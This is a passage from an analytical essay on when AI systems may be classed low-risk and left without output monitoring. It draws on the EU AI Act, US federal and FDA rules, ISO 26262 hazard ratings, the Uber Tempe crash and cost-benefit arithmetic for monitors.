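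Saying nothing about risky uses doesn't always keep general-purpose software out of the high-risk class. If a company presents a translation tool as suitable for almost anything, and a high-risk use is feasible and foreseeable, the European Commission treats that use as part of the intended purpose. Forbidding such uses in the terms of service is not enough if the sales brochure shows a traffic control centre using the product. The buyer can also change the classification. A bus company that buys a translation tool for tourists and installs it in its control room may take on the provider's duties.

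For roads and utilities, the class also depends on who runs them. The European Commission lists AI that monitors traffic and adjusts traffic lights as high-risk, but only if the road authority or operator using it is a "critical entity". National governments decide which organisations are critical entities under a separate EU directive. Two cities could therefore run identical traffic-light software at equally busy junctions, with only one subject to the Act's monitoring duties. Software that analyses traffic flow without changing the lights isn't high-risk in either city, because it doesn't directly protect anyone's safety.

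A system that is not high-risk under one part of the Act can also be high-risk under another. The Commission's draft describes a system that monitors a driver's face and posture for signs of drowsiness and can take control of the car and stop it. Annex III lists emotion recognition, but detecting fatigue does not count because fatigue is a physical state, and the draft calls such systems "not considered high-risk". However, stopping a car to prevent an accident is a safety function under the Commission's definition. A carmaker that reads only the Annex III example could miss that the same system may be high-risk as part of a product.

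### When the reason for the low class is a backup

The European Commission gives an example from gas supply of a system outside the high-risk class, a tool that analyses operating data to predict when a pipeline needs maintenance. The Commission places it outside the class because the tool doesn't directly control safety functions and existing safety systems continue to operate independently.

Without those safety systems, the classification would be hard to defend. If the tool wrongly predicts that a worn section of pipe is sound, the operator may leave it in place until it leaks. The Commission counts AI that detects the need for maintenance in critical infrastructure as a safety component if skipping the maintenance could directly lead to physical harm. It also advises anyone classifying such a component to consider whether a redundant or backup system could prevent the harm.

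The pipeline tool is low-risk because an independent safeguard exists, so its owner can't use the classification to justify having no safeguard. If the operator removes an automatic shut-off valve because the predictions have been good for three years, the reason for the classification no longer holds, even though the software hasn't changed.

The Commission applies this reasoning unevenly. It places a road-maintenance predictor outside the high-risk class because the tool is one precaution among several and the road is safe without it. But it lists a system that recognises heavy objects on vulnerable bridges as high-risk, even though it describes that system as an addition not needed to manage the bridge. This is probably because inspectors can still find a damaged road surface, whereas nothing else may detect an overloaded bridge in time. The exclusion of robots that patrol heating plants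 is harder to explain. The Commission excludes them because they can only detect problems and can't act on them, yet its own list of safety functions includes detecting dangerous situations.

The draft also sets no standard for how reliable or independent a backup must be. An alarm that uses the same pressure sensor as the prediction tool could fail when the tool does. Until the Commission or a court clarifies this, an owner who relies on a backup to stay outside the class should record the backup and the harm it would prevent.

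### Exceptions for minor tasks

Article 6(3) lets a provider take a system out of the high-risk class even though its use is on the Annex III list. It does not apply to AI that is high-risk as part of a regulated product. The system has to meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the grade applied for or finding duplicate documents.
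- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed, for example by making a finished text clearer.
- It detects patterns in people's past decisions, or departures from them, such as odd marks from one teacher. It must not replace or influence a completed assessment without proper human review.
- It prepares for an assessment, for example by finding the legal provisions that an official needs for a benefits claim.

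None of these exceptions apply to a system that profiles people. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work.

Few real-time systems that act on their own will qualify. Under every condition except the narrow procedural task, a person makes the actual assessment, before or after the software does its part. Procedural tasks can run at any speed, but the European Commission doesn't treat scoring or ranking inputs as merely procedural. A provider also can't divide a system into small modules and exempt each one, because the Commission looks at their combined effect on the decision.

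A system that meets one of the conditions for an exception counts as posing no significant risk, even if some risk remains, and the Commission rules out any separate assessment of how much risk remains. The provider has to document the system's purpose, why the use is on the Annex III list, which exception applies and why the system doesn't profile anyone. The document doesn't have to include an error rate or a time to harm, so an owner who receives it learns what kind of task the system performs but may not learn how often it fails.

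The provider must also register the exempted system in an EU database. The July 2026 amendments shortened the registration form, but providers must still register, write the assessment and give it to authorities on request. The Commission encourages deployers to check the database before they buy. Authorities can review the classification, order corrections and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules. These records make an exempted system easier to question than a fraud model, which doesn't have to be registered because its use isn't on the Annex III list.

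### Adding a person does not lower the class

According to the European Commission, a human approval step doesn't by itself make a system low-risk if its use is on the Annex III list. The class depends on the intended purpose, and software that ranks job applicants has the same purpose whether or not a manager approves the ranking. Human involvement can, however, help show that the software's task is minor enough for one of the exceptions. Legal 500 similarly advises employers that a recruitment system may still be high-risk even if a human formally makes the final decision.

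Automation bias is a good reason for the Commission's position. If a reviewer's signature were enough to lower an application's risk class, providers could add a reviewer who has ten seconds per case and would no longer have to check whether that reviewer catches any errors.

Having no human reviewer doesn't lower the risk class of a system that is too fast for people to monitor, because its intended purpose is the same. The owner has to classify the system first and then, if it is high-risk, work out what kind of oversight is possible.

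### Two American regimes

US federal agencies follow a different test for their own use of AI. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, calls AI "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Unlike Annex III, which classifies systems by their purpose, this test depends on what the output does. Agencies will find it difficult to avoid for a fast system, because they can hardly argue that a decision rested mainly on something else when the output took effect before anyone had seen it.

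The memorandum sets minimum practices for high-impact AI, including testing before use, an impact assessment, ongoing monitoring, operator training, human oversight and a way for people to appeal. Agencies don't have to follow these practices for other AI.

An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system. The officer must find in writing that following the practice would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency must track its waivers and report them to the budget office.

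Ongoing monitoring and human oversight are separate practices in the memorandum, so an agency must justify waiving each one separately. If a robot becomes more dangerous when a person interrupts it, for example, that could justify waiving the part of human oversight that calls for interruptions. It would not justify waiving ongoing monitoring, because analysing the robot's records the next day does not interrupt it.

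In US medical regulation, a lack of time for review is a reason to regulate software more. Clinical decision support software gives health professionals recommendations about their patients, and federal law exempts some of it from regulation as a medical device. One condition of the exemption is that the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

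The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) said in its 2022 guidance that software for time-critical decisions does not qualify for the exemption, because a doctor in an emergency may not have time to consider other information and is more likely to accept whatever the software suggests. The FDA kept this rule when it revised the guidance in January 2026. Software that suggests treatment options for a doctor to consider before the next appointment may be exempt, but software that raises an alarm when a patient shows signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is a medical device.

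## Testing a low-risk classification before relying on it

It makes sense to match oversight to risk, because reviewers who have to read everything have less time for the outputs that matter. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) build a scheme on this principle in *AI and Human Oversight*. People review individual decisions only where the risk is medium or high. A low-risk system runs by itself while people monitor its performance and step in when something looks wrong. One of their examples is software that processes reports of non-serious side effects in clinical trials and passes the cases it can't handle to a person.

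Even the lowest class in this scheme comes with some monitoring. An owner who wants no monitoring at all is relying much more heavily on the classification, and should find out who made it and then ask five questions about it.

### Who chose the class

The provider usually chooses its product's risk class and also pays the resulting compliance costs. A study for the European Commission's 2021 impact assessment, cited in appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, estimated that a firm of 50 people would spend €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year to make one product comply with the AI Act's high-risk rules. A provider that chooses the low-risk class avoids almost all of that cost.

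The provider also writes most of the evidence. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, how a provider describes a system directly determines its regulatory status. The provider's description has less influence on the test of whether a product's failure would endanger anyone.

Letting providers classify their own systems first makes sense because they know those systems better than any outsider does, no authority could classify every application in Europe, and a provider that cheats risks a fine. But a provider can also choose the wrong class by honest mistake. Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not?*, gave 78 employees of a large company a web tool that turned the Act's rules into a series of questions. Eleven of them classified one of their own projects while researchers watched, and the other 67 used the tool alone. Participants had trouble with the legal definitions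 and the scope of the Act, although clear explanations and examples helped. The study mainly examined what people need to classify well, so it doesn't show how often they get the class wrong.

There is better evidence on how often the class is unclear. In appliedAI's *Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), which used a draft of the Act, reviewers could not tell whether a system was high-risk in 40 per cent of cases. For the 628 startups, appliedAI Institute for Europe used a language model and legal experts to classify 2,451 uses of AI from public descriptions. They could not classify 69 of the startups, about one in nine, because information was missing or the class depended on how customers would use the product.

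Of the other 559 startups, 25.4 per cent had at least one high-risk use. The Commission had expected 5 to 15 per cent of AI applications to be high-risk, and appliedAI Institute for Europe concludes that this estimate does not hold for German startups. But the Commission was counting applications, while the institute classed each startup by its riskiest use. The startups had about four uses each. If each use independently had a 7 per cent chance of being high-risk, about 25 per cent of startups with four uses would have at least one high-risk use. So the figures don't show that high-risk uses are more common than the Commission expected, or that startups are choosing classes that are too low.

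An owner can run a small version of this exercise by asking two people who don't bear the cost of compliance to classify the system separately. If they disagree, the owner should find out which assumption they differ on.

### Does the class depend on a person who can step in?

Carmakers classify hazards with ISO 26262, an international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Engineers list what could go wrong and rate each hazard on three scales:

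- **Severity** runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, injuries that may kill.
- **Exposure** runs from E0 to E4 and measures how likely the car is to be in a situation where the failure would be dangerous.
- **Controllability** runs from C0 to C3 and measures how easily the driver, or someone else involved, could avoid the harm by reacting in time.

The three ratings together give either a safety level from A to D, with D the strictest, or "QM" (quality management), which means that the maker's ordinary quality control is enough and the standard sets no safety integrity requirement. *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System* (Brewer, Becker and colleagues, 2018), a report for the US road safety agency NHTSA, reprints the table that engineers use. When all three ratings are 1 or above, the table is equivalent to adding them, and a sum of 6 or less gives QM, 7 gives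 A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D.

Here is a hazard with severity S2 and exposure E3:

| Can someone avoid the harm? | Sum | Level |
|---|---|---|
| C1, simply controllable | 2 + 3 + 1 = 6 | QM |
| C2, normally controllable | 2 + 3 + 2 = 7 | A |
| C3, difficult to control or uncontrollable | 2 + 3 + 3 = 8 | B |

The three rows differ only in the chance that somebody prevents the crash. The crash would injure people just as badly in each, and the dangerous situation would come up just as often. Brewer and colleagues point out that even a hazard with the highest severity can be rated QM, and that the rating doesn't make it any less severe.

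An owner who argues against monitoring because nobody can react in time is treating the hazard as C3. That owner can't also argue that the application is low-risk by citing a QM rating that engineers reached by assuming C1, because that rating depends on a person being able to react in time.

A hazard's rating can depend heavily on whether the driver is assumed to be paying attention. Brewer and colleagues rated five hazards of automated lane centring, which steers a car to keep it in its lane. Four of the five were level B with an attentive driver but rose to D with an inattentive one. The fifth, in which the system actively steers the car out of its lane, was D in both cases. They included the inattentive driver because of reports that people were misusing such systems. For cars with no driver, they found no clear guidance in the standard and assumed C3.

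One of the four hazards that rose to D is an unexpected loss of lane centring, much like the one in the Chinese motorway crash of October 2022. The driver in that crash reacted quickly, but even a quick reaction doesn't always bring the hazard under control.

A carmaker might reply that its cars make sure the driver is paying attention. Brewer and colleagues accept this if the mechanism is reliable, but they describe a similar safeguard on trains that sometimes fails. Many locomotives have a device that cuts the throttle and applies the brakes unless the driver responds to a prompt, typically within 30 seconds. The device has greatly reduced accidents caused by sleeping drivers, but some drivers learn to reset it by habit while in a light sleep. Brewer and colleagues suspect drivers could learn to do the same in a car that only checks for a hand on the steering wheel.

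A stronger reply is that a machine can take the person's place. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) proposes supplementing the standard with a rating for driverless vehicles called transferability. It measures whether a vehicle can hand control to a backup and reach a safe state before the hazard causes harm. The rating runs from T0 (a seamless backup) to T3 (no usable backup).

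They separate the rating that the designers claim from the one that tests support in a particular place:

> gap = achievable rating − designed rating

Suppose the designers claim T1 because the vehicle can pull over onto the hard shoulder. On a bridge with no shoulder, it may only be able to stop in its lane, which might be T2. If so, the gap between the claim and the test result is one, and the maker has to qualify the claim, test further or keep the vehicle off such roads. If the gap is two or more, the claim is invalid for those conditions. Shinde and colleagues base the rating on the lower end of the range that the tests support. A backup that works in all 100 tests has shown a success rate of at least about 97 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

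The owner of any real-time system, not just a car, can defend a low-risk classification without a human monitor if a tested backup does the job that the classification assumed a human would do. But the backup needs something to trigger it, so the owner has replaced human monitoring with automatic monitoring.

A system's legal class won't always show that it depends on people to catch its mistakes. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) note in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act does not treat a design that encourages over-reliance as a reason to class a system as high-risk. A translation tool that presents every sentence with the same confidence gets the same class as one that marks doubtful words, although users of the first tool are less likely to catch a mistake.

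### Does it cover one output or all of them?

Suppose a system produces 100 million outputs a day. One output in 100,000 is wrong, and one wrong output in 1,000 harms somebody.

> 100,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 1,000 wrong outputs a day
>
> 1,000 ÷ 1,000 = 1 harm a day

A year of operating this system adds up to 365 harms, but someone who classifies it by picturing a single output sees a one-in-100-million chance of harm and calls it negligible. It is easy to do this without noticing, because most classification methods start from a single case. In ISO 26262, for example, none of the three ratings depends on how many cars the maker sells.

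The result also depends heavily on the error rate. If one output in 10,000 is wrong, the system causes ten harms a day. An owner who has never checked outputs in use may not know which of the two rates is correct.

Fifty companies with two million outputs a day each would together do the same harm as one large system with 100 million, but each would cause only one case every 50 days and might pass as low-risk. The large system's owner might object that adding up the harm therefore penalises success. That is a fair complaint about how the rules treat small companies, but it does little to justify classifying the large system as low-risk, because that system harms as many people as the fifty small ones combined. Its owner can also spread the cost of developing a monitor over 50 times as many outputs as each small company can.

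Whether to monitor the software depends on how much harm a monitor could prevent and at what cost, even if the people who used to do the work made more mistakes. If they harmed two people a day and the software harms one, that is a good reason to use the software, but a monitor might still prevent some of the remaining 365 cases a year.

The best defence of a low-risk classification is that a wrong output causes, at worst, a few seconds of irritation. Even 1,000 wrong outputs a day would then cause less than three hours of irritation in total, spread over 1,000 people. An owner who can show that no wrong output does more harm than this has passed the test at any volume.

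### Could many copies fail together?

The calculation above does not show how the errors are distributed. *Planning for Mistakes*, a textbook chapter on systems that use machine learning, compares software with the steel axles of a train. Axles break largely independently of one another, so engineers can calculate how much safety a spare provides. But copies of a program fail on the same inputs, and even separately trained models tend to make similar mistakes if their training data are the same.

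The chapter describes a hypothetical obstacle detector for driverless trains that is right 99.99 per cent of the time but consistently fails to detect wheelchair users. A very good average can conceal errors like this. Suppose that one in 100,000 of the system's 100 million daily inputs shows a wheelchair user, and the model misses every one and makes no other mistakes. Its overall error rate is one in 100,000, as before, but its error rate for wheelchair users is 100 per cent on every train that uses the model. The estimate that one error in 1,000 causes harm may also be far too low for people whom a train fails to detect.

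Errors can also bunch in time. If a fraud model wrongly blocks 1,000 payments across a country in a day, most of those customers use another card. But if an update makes the model block every card from one bank on a Saturday evening, the bank's phone lines jam and some customers can't pay for a taxi home. Someone who classified the model by considering a single refused card would have missed this.

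Attackers can also exploit a shared weakness. *Planning for Mistakes* describes how a sticker on a platform can stop trains because their software consistently mistakes the sticker for an obstacle. Similarly, a thief who finds a kind of purchase that a fraud model always approves can repeat it in every shop that uses the model.

Owners can point out that when machines share a model, engineers can send a correction to every copy overnight, which is much faster than retraining thousands of clerks. Engineers can also try a new version on 1 per cent of the machines first. These are real advantages, but both depend on output monitoring, because someone has to notice an error before anyone can correct it, and a trial is useful only if someone compares the outputs of those machines with the rest.

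It is better to limit the harm with something outside the model. The chapter mentions pressure sensors in train doors, which would keep the doors from trapping a passenger even if the camera model failed on every train at once.

### Has the use changed?

A classification applies to a system doing a particular job, and people often reuse parts for other jobs. For example, Brewer and colleagues rated a sudden loss of electric power steering assistance at level B, on the assumption that an alert driver is holding the wheel and can steer without help. Switching off the assistance can even be the safe response to a fault. When lane-centring software uses the same motor to steer the car, that assumption no longer holds, and switching off the motor may leave nobody steering.

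*Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) concludes that engineers have to re-analyse older parts when they automate a vehicle, because the parts must then meet stricter requirements than their designers planned for. Brewer and colleagues warn that this work can easily "fall through the cracks" between the steering team and the automation team.

Farm software can change class in a similar way. The European Commission does not consider software that optimises irrigation a safety component, but it does include software that chooses where to spray chemicals, even if the purpose is to save chemicals. Its reason is that the spraying software might not account for people nearby. A farm that starts using its irrigation software to direct a sprayer therefore changes the risk, even if the code stays the same.

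Other changes are even easier to miss. The number of outputs may grow fiftyfold, or the employee who confirms unusual cases may leave and not be replaced. According to the National Academies, most safety standards already require makers to test and recertify a system after changing it. The Academies expect machine learning to need more, because makers update models continually and the surroundings in which the models operate also change.

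A system's risk class can change while the system stays the same. In July 2026, the European Union narrowed its definition of a safety component because it considered that the old one risked making too many systems high-risk. The new definition was meant to be proportionate and may well be better, but a provider that had planned to monitor a system because of the old one could drop the plan without learning anything new about how often the system fails. When a system's class falls, its owner should check whether the reason was new evidence about the system or a change in the definition.

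An owner can write down the assumptions behind a low-risk classification and review the classification only when one of them stops being true. This is more practical than repeating the full classification after every update, which owners can't do, especially if the model changes daily. For a fraud model, the assumptions might be that it handles fewer than two million payments a day, that staff can reverse a wrong block within an hour, and that no hospital or pharmacy uses it. Someone other than the engineers may have to watch for these changes, because a sales team can make all three assumptions false without changing the software.

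### What would show that the class is wrong?

Imagine that an owner has classed a harmful system as low-risk. This is how the mistake can protect itself:

1. The system is low-risk, so nobody checks its outputs.
2. Nobody checks its outputs, so nobody records the wrong ones or the harm they do.
3. At the next review there is no record of harm, so the owner concludes that the system is low-risk.

The reasoning is circular because a harmful system that nobody watches would leave the file empty, just as a harmless one would. The empty file supports the classification only if the owner would have heard about any harm.

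A year without reports of harm is stronger evidence of safety when the owner is more likely to hear about each case. Suppose a system harms ten people a year. If each case has a 50 per cent chance of reaching the owner, the chance of hearing about none of them is 0.5 to the tenth power, or about one in 1,000. A year without reports would then be strong evidence that the system does not harm ten people a year. If each case has only a 2 per cent chance, the chance of hearing about none is 0.98 to the tenth power, or 82 per cent, so the owner would probably hear nothing even though ten people had been harmed.

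The owner learns of a case only if the victim notices the harm, connects it with the system and knows whom to tell. An operator who loses a finger to a table saw will do all three. A patient who receives the wrong drug because of a mistranslation may never learn the cause. Customers notice when a shop refuses their card, but they can't tell whether the fraud model made a mistake, and many pay another way.

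Authorities are unlikely to fill the gap, because the EU AI Act's duty to report serious incidents covers only high-risk systems.

A trial before launch can also miss harms that are rare per output but frequent at full volume. A statistical rule of thumb is that if none of *n* independent outputs causes harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 3 in *n*, at 95 per cent confidence. A trial of one million outputs without any harm is therefore compatible with a rate of three harms per million, which would mean 300 harms a day in a system that produces 100 million outputs a day. Even this limit assumes that somebody followed up every output and that the trial resembled real use.

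The National Academies observe that companies can introduce machine learning so quickly that people trust a system's performance until failures come to light. In lower-risk sectors, people commonly accept a demonstration or a testimonial as sufficient evidence. The National Academies want makers of safety-critical systems to demonstrate safety before broad use instead of waiting for accidents. Waiting works even less well for an unmonitored system, because accidents may happen without anyone linking them to it.

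An owner can test a low-risk classification without monitoring the system permanently, which would defeat the purpose of classifying it. Two other methods take less work. The owner can check a sample of outputs for a limited period, or find out whether complaints are a reliable source by taking 100 outputs already known to be wrong and counting how many led to a complaint. If 60 did, a lack of complaints is some evidence that errors are rare, but if none did, it is very little evidence.

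Some owners can also avoid the problem entirely, because the design of their system limits the worst thing it can do.

### A toy that picks songs

The European Commission gives software that recommends music in a connected toy as an example of AI that is not a safety component. Suppose the toy chooses from 2,000 children's songs stored with the manufacturer, and its loudspeaker can't exceed a safe volume whatever the software does.

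The toy's low-risk classification doesn't depend on a parent stepping in. If the software chooses badly, the child hears a dull song, whether or not an adult is in the room. Scale doesn't add much risk either. With 100 million songs a day and one bad choice in 100,000, about 1,000 children a day hear something they don't like. If an update makes every toy play the same lullaby all afternoon, the manufacturer will get many complaints, but nobody will be hurt. The toy is also still doing the job it did when the manufacturer classified it.

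The toy also passes the fifth test, even without data from use. The software can only choose from the 2,000 songs. At three minutes each, one person can listen to all of them in 100 hours before the toy goes on sale, and will then have heard the worst output it can produce. The manufacturer can reasonably leave out output monitoring.

That conclusion would no longer hold if the manufacturer connected the toy to an open streaming service. Nobody could listen to the whole catalogue, and some of the songs would be unsuitable for children. The manufacturer would have to answer the fourth and fifth questions again, even if the recommendation software stayed the same.

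Many other real-time functions pass the test for similar reasons. *Planning for Mistakes* describes full automation as reasonable when mistakes do little harm or users can undo them, and gives the example of software that rearranges a presentation slide. A user who dislikes the new layout sees it immediately and can restore the old one.

A payment-fraud model is also outside the EU's high-risk class, but it does much worse on these tests. One faulty update can block thousands of customers at once, and a wrongly blocked payment may leave no evidence that the model was wrong. Its owner needs a reason beyond the classification to leave it unmonitored.

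## Other reasons given for leaving monitoring out, and how far each holds

An owner who can't rely on a low-risk classification may still argue against monitoring because the model passed its tests and hasn't changed since, false alarms would do more damage than the errors, a monitor would cost more than it saves, or nobody yet knows the right answer when the output appears. Each argument is true of some systems, and the owner of a payment-fraud model might make all four.

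### The model passed its tests and has not changed

The makers of a frozen model stop training it before release, so the same input normally keeps producing the same output. This makes its test results more valuable than those of a model that keeps learning in use, which go out of date as the model changes. An owner who has paid for thorough testing can reasonably ask what a monitor would add.

Thorough testing can go well beyond an accuracy score. Regulations in industries such as nuclear energy and air-traffic control require a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, present a method called AMLAS for building a safety case for a machine-learning component. It has six stages:

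1. Engineers describe the component's job and surroundings, and the safety requirements it has to meet.
2. They translate these into requirements that they can test a model against.
3. They collect data and show that it is relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.
4. They train the model and record the reasons for their choices.
5. They verify the model, independently of its development, on data that the developers haven't used.
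6. They install it in the real system, test it there and plan how to monitor it.

Paterson and colleagues give the example of a car that must recognise stop signs. Once a sign is within 80 metres, the software must detect it in 95 per cent of video frames and place it within 1.2 metres of its true position. False detections must occur in less than 1 per cent of frames. These figures make sense only for this car. Missing one frame in 20 is tolerable because the camera sees the same sign many times. At 30 frames a second, a false-detection rate of 1 per cent would produce 18 false detections a minute, so the car's other software must not brake because of a single frame. The verification data concentrate on hard cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and poor light.

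If the evidence is sound, AMLAS can establish that this model, in this car and on the kinds of road the engineers described, meets its safety requirements, but it can't guarantee that the description was complete or will stay true. For that reason, its sixth stage includes two kinds of monitoring. One checks the component against its requirements while it runs, and the other looks for changes in the surroundings that make the requirements out of date. Because AMLAS includes this monitoring, an owner can't justify leaving it out by citing an AMLAS safety case.

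Paterson and colleagues give an example of what the second kind can find. After software that helps diagnose prostate cancer went into clinical use, its developers had to revise their list of hazards. One new hazard was that the software could correctly report cancer on a scan but mark too little of the affected tissue. A test that only counted correct diagnoses would score such an output as a success.

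#### How much testing is enough

The number of trials also limits what testing before launch can show. If a system fails with probability *p* in each independent trial, the chance of *n* trials in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*. A system that passes *n* trials without a failure could therefore still have a failure rate of about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this rule of thumb the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons, citing a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley.

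Under the rule, an owner who wants to show that fewer than one output in 10,000 is wrong needs 30,000 correct outputs in a row, which is feasible if somebody knows the right answers. Rare failures are much harder to test for. Showing that a machine fails less than once in ten million hours takes about 30 million hours without a failure, which is more than 3,400 years for one machine, or nearly three and a half years for 1,000 machines running day and night. If one failure occurs along the way, the total rises to about 47 million hours.

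Developers of driverless cars faced this problem early on. RAND, an American research organisation, examined whether test drives could show that such cars were safe. It reported that Americans suffered 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. By the rule of three, a test fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate was no higher. Google had 55 test vehicles at the time, so each would have had to drive five million miles, which would take 19 years at 30 miles an hour around the clock.

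The gap can be just as wide for a single component. The best image-recognition model the National Academies knew of at the end of 2024 classified 97.0 per cent of the pictures in a standard test correctly. They compare this with a common baseline for safety-critical systems of one error in a billion, which makes the model's error rate 30 million times too high. They conclude that machine-learning methods alone can't close the gap, and that engineers have to design a safe system around an unreliable component, for example by adding fault detection or other sensors. On this view, a monitor is part of what makes the system good enough to release.

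#### Why a frozen model can get worse

Freezing a model doesn't protect it from drift. Suppose a model misreads one in 1,000 scans from a hospital's old scanner and one in 20 from a new type of scanner. As the new type's share of the scans rises from 1 per cent to 10 per cent, the model's overall error rate rises from about 1.5 to 5.9 in 1,000. The rate has roughly quadrupled, although the model itself hasn't changed.

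Researchers have found such losses in several kinds of system. The National Academies report that models trained on scans from particular MRI machines lose accuracy on scans from others, and that systems for diagnosing pneumonia and retinal disease do badly on data from other hospitals. They also describe a drone controller that learned a racetrack by trial and error and beat the Swiss champion by half a second, but lost easily to human champions after a small change to the track.

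Developers can't always prevent this by training a system to cope with new conditions. *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems* cites a study of software that outlines polyps in medical images. The software had been trained with methods designed for this purpose, but it still detected a significantly smaller share of polyps when the hospital or lighting changed. In most of the research the paper reviews, the failures were discovered only through demanding tests on unfamiliar data. Most developers instead test on a portion of their original data that they set aside, which resembles the training data more closely than it resembles what the system will encounter in real use.

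These studies compare hospitals, machines and racetracks. They show that a frozen model can lose accuracy when its surroundings change, but not how quickly this happens to a typical system. A model may stay accurate for years if its surroundings hardly change, but a fraud model will probably lose accuracy much sooner because thieves look for payments that it approves.

Testing a system and then freezing it can justify leaving monitoring out when the tests cover everything the system could do, as with the toy that picks from 2,000 stored songs. In a more open setting, good test results can still justify lighter monitoring. If a safety case shows that a detector works except in the thickest fog, its owner may need little more than a program that measures the fog.

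### False alarms would do more harm than the errors

A false alarm can be dangerous. In the stop-sign example, Paterson and colleagues treat an imaginary sign as a safety hazard, because a car that stops for no reason may be hit from behind. If errors are rare and the monitor often reacts to correct outputs, switching the monitor off could make the system safer. Uber's engineers had this worry about the test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018.

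The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's own recordings. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system, and it was travelling at about 71 kilometres an hour at night. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crossing. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

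| Seconds before impact | What the driving system did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected the woman and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Reclassified her as an unknown object that was standing still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Classified her as a vehicle again, then switched several times between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | Classified her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her |
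| 1.2 | Classified her as a bicycle in the car's path, recognised an emergency and suppressed braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |

Uber deliberately built in the one-second delay. Its engineers defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a very abrupt change in braking. When the system detected one, it waited a second while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. Uber told the NTSB that it was concerned false alarms could cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres. If the permitted braking could still prevent a collision after that second, the system would brake. If not, it would sound an alert and slow down gently, rather than brake hard to make the impact less severe.

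The plan relied on the operator in the driver's seat to take over, but the system did not alert her when the suppression began. Her phone was streaming a television show. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 63 kilometres an hour.

In Uber's defense, the NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or soften it. The NTSB also accepted that a brief suppression may be technically reasonable in an experimental system that makes many mistakes. It objected that Uber had removed one safeguard without making sure that the other would work. In the autumn of 2017 Uber had cut each car's crew from two people to one, and it rarely looked at the recordings from the cameras pointed at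 its operators. People are poor at watching for rare errors, so an owner who suppresses an automatic check because of its false alarms can't assume that a person will do the job instead.

The car also had Volvo's own emergency braking, which was off whenever Uber's system was driving. It was off because the two systems could conflict, not because of false alarms. Their radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritise one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. Volvo's system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 16 kilometres an hour in the other three.

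After the crash, Uber solved both technical problems and kept Volvo's braking on. It also gradually shortened the suppression period, testing the effect as it went, and then removed it. The company reported no increase in false alarms, although it was now testing at no more than 40 kilometres an hour instead of 72, and false alarms might have increased at the old speed. Uber's changes still show that engineers can measure the false alarms they fear and change the design in steps.

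An owner can measure a monitor's false alarms before giving it any power to act. For a month, the monitor only records when it would have intervened, and somebody then counts how many of those interventions would have been mistakes. A false alarm during this trial does almost no harm, because the car doesn't brake and the customer's payment goes through.

If a monitor raises many false alarms, the owner can choose a milder response. A car can warn the driver or ease off the accelerator when the evidence is weak, and brake hard only when it is strong. A bank can ask customers to confirm a payment on their phones instead of refusing it. The false-alarm argument holds only if even the mildest useful response would do more harm than the errors it prevents. Judging that requires numbers, as does judging the broader complaint about cost.

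### A monitor would cost more than it saves

Money that an owner spends on a monitor can't pay for better training data or more staff to handle complaints. If errors are rare and cheap, a monitor may be a waste of money. A monitor pays when

> error probability × share caught in time × harm per error > false-alarm probability × cost of a false alarm + running cost

The left side is the harm the monitor prevents per output, and the right side is what the monitor costs per output. Suppose a system gets one output in 100,000 wrong, an error probability of 0.00001. The monitor catches 80 per cent of the errors in time and raises a false alarm on one output in 1,000. Each false alarm costs €2, and running the monitor costs €0.0001 per output.

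| | Each error does €1,000 of harm | Each error does €100 of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented per output | 0.00001 × 0.8 × €1,000 = €0.0080 | 0.00001 × 0.8 × €100 = €0.0008 |
| Cost per output | 0.001 × €2 + €0.0001 = €0.0021 | €0.0021 |
| Result for two million outputs a day | Gain of €11,800 | Loss of €2,600 |

The break-even point is €262.50 of harm per error. Below that, the owner's objection is right, at least for this monitor.

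Most of the cost in this example comes from false alarms, which cost 20 times as much as running the monitor, so an owner who wants to save money should look at them first. If customers can clear a false alarm by tapping a button, and this cuts the cost of each alarm from €2 to €0.20, the break-even point falls to €37.50. The monitor then saves money even when an error does only €100 of harm.

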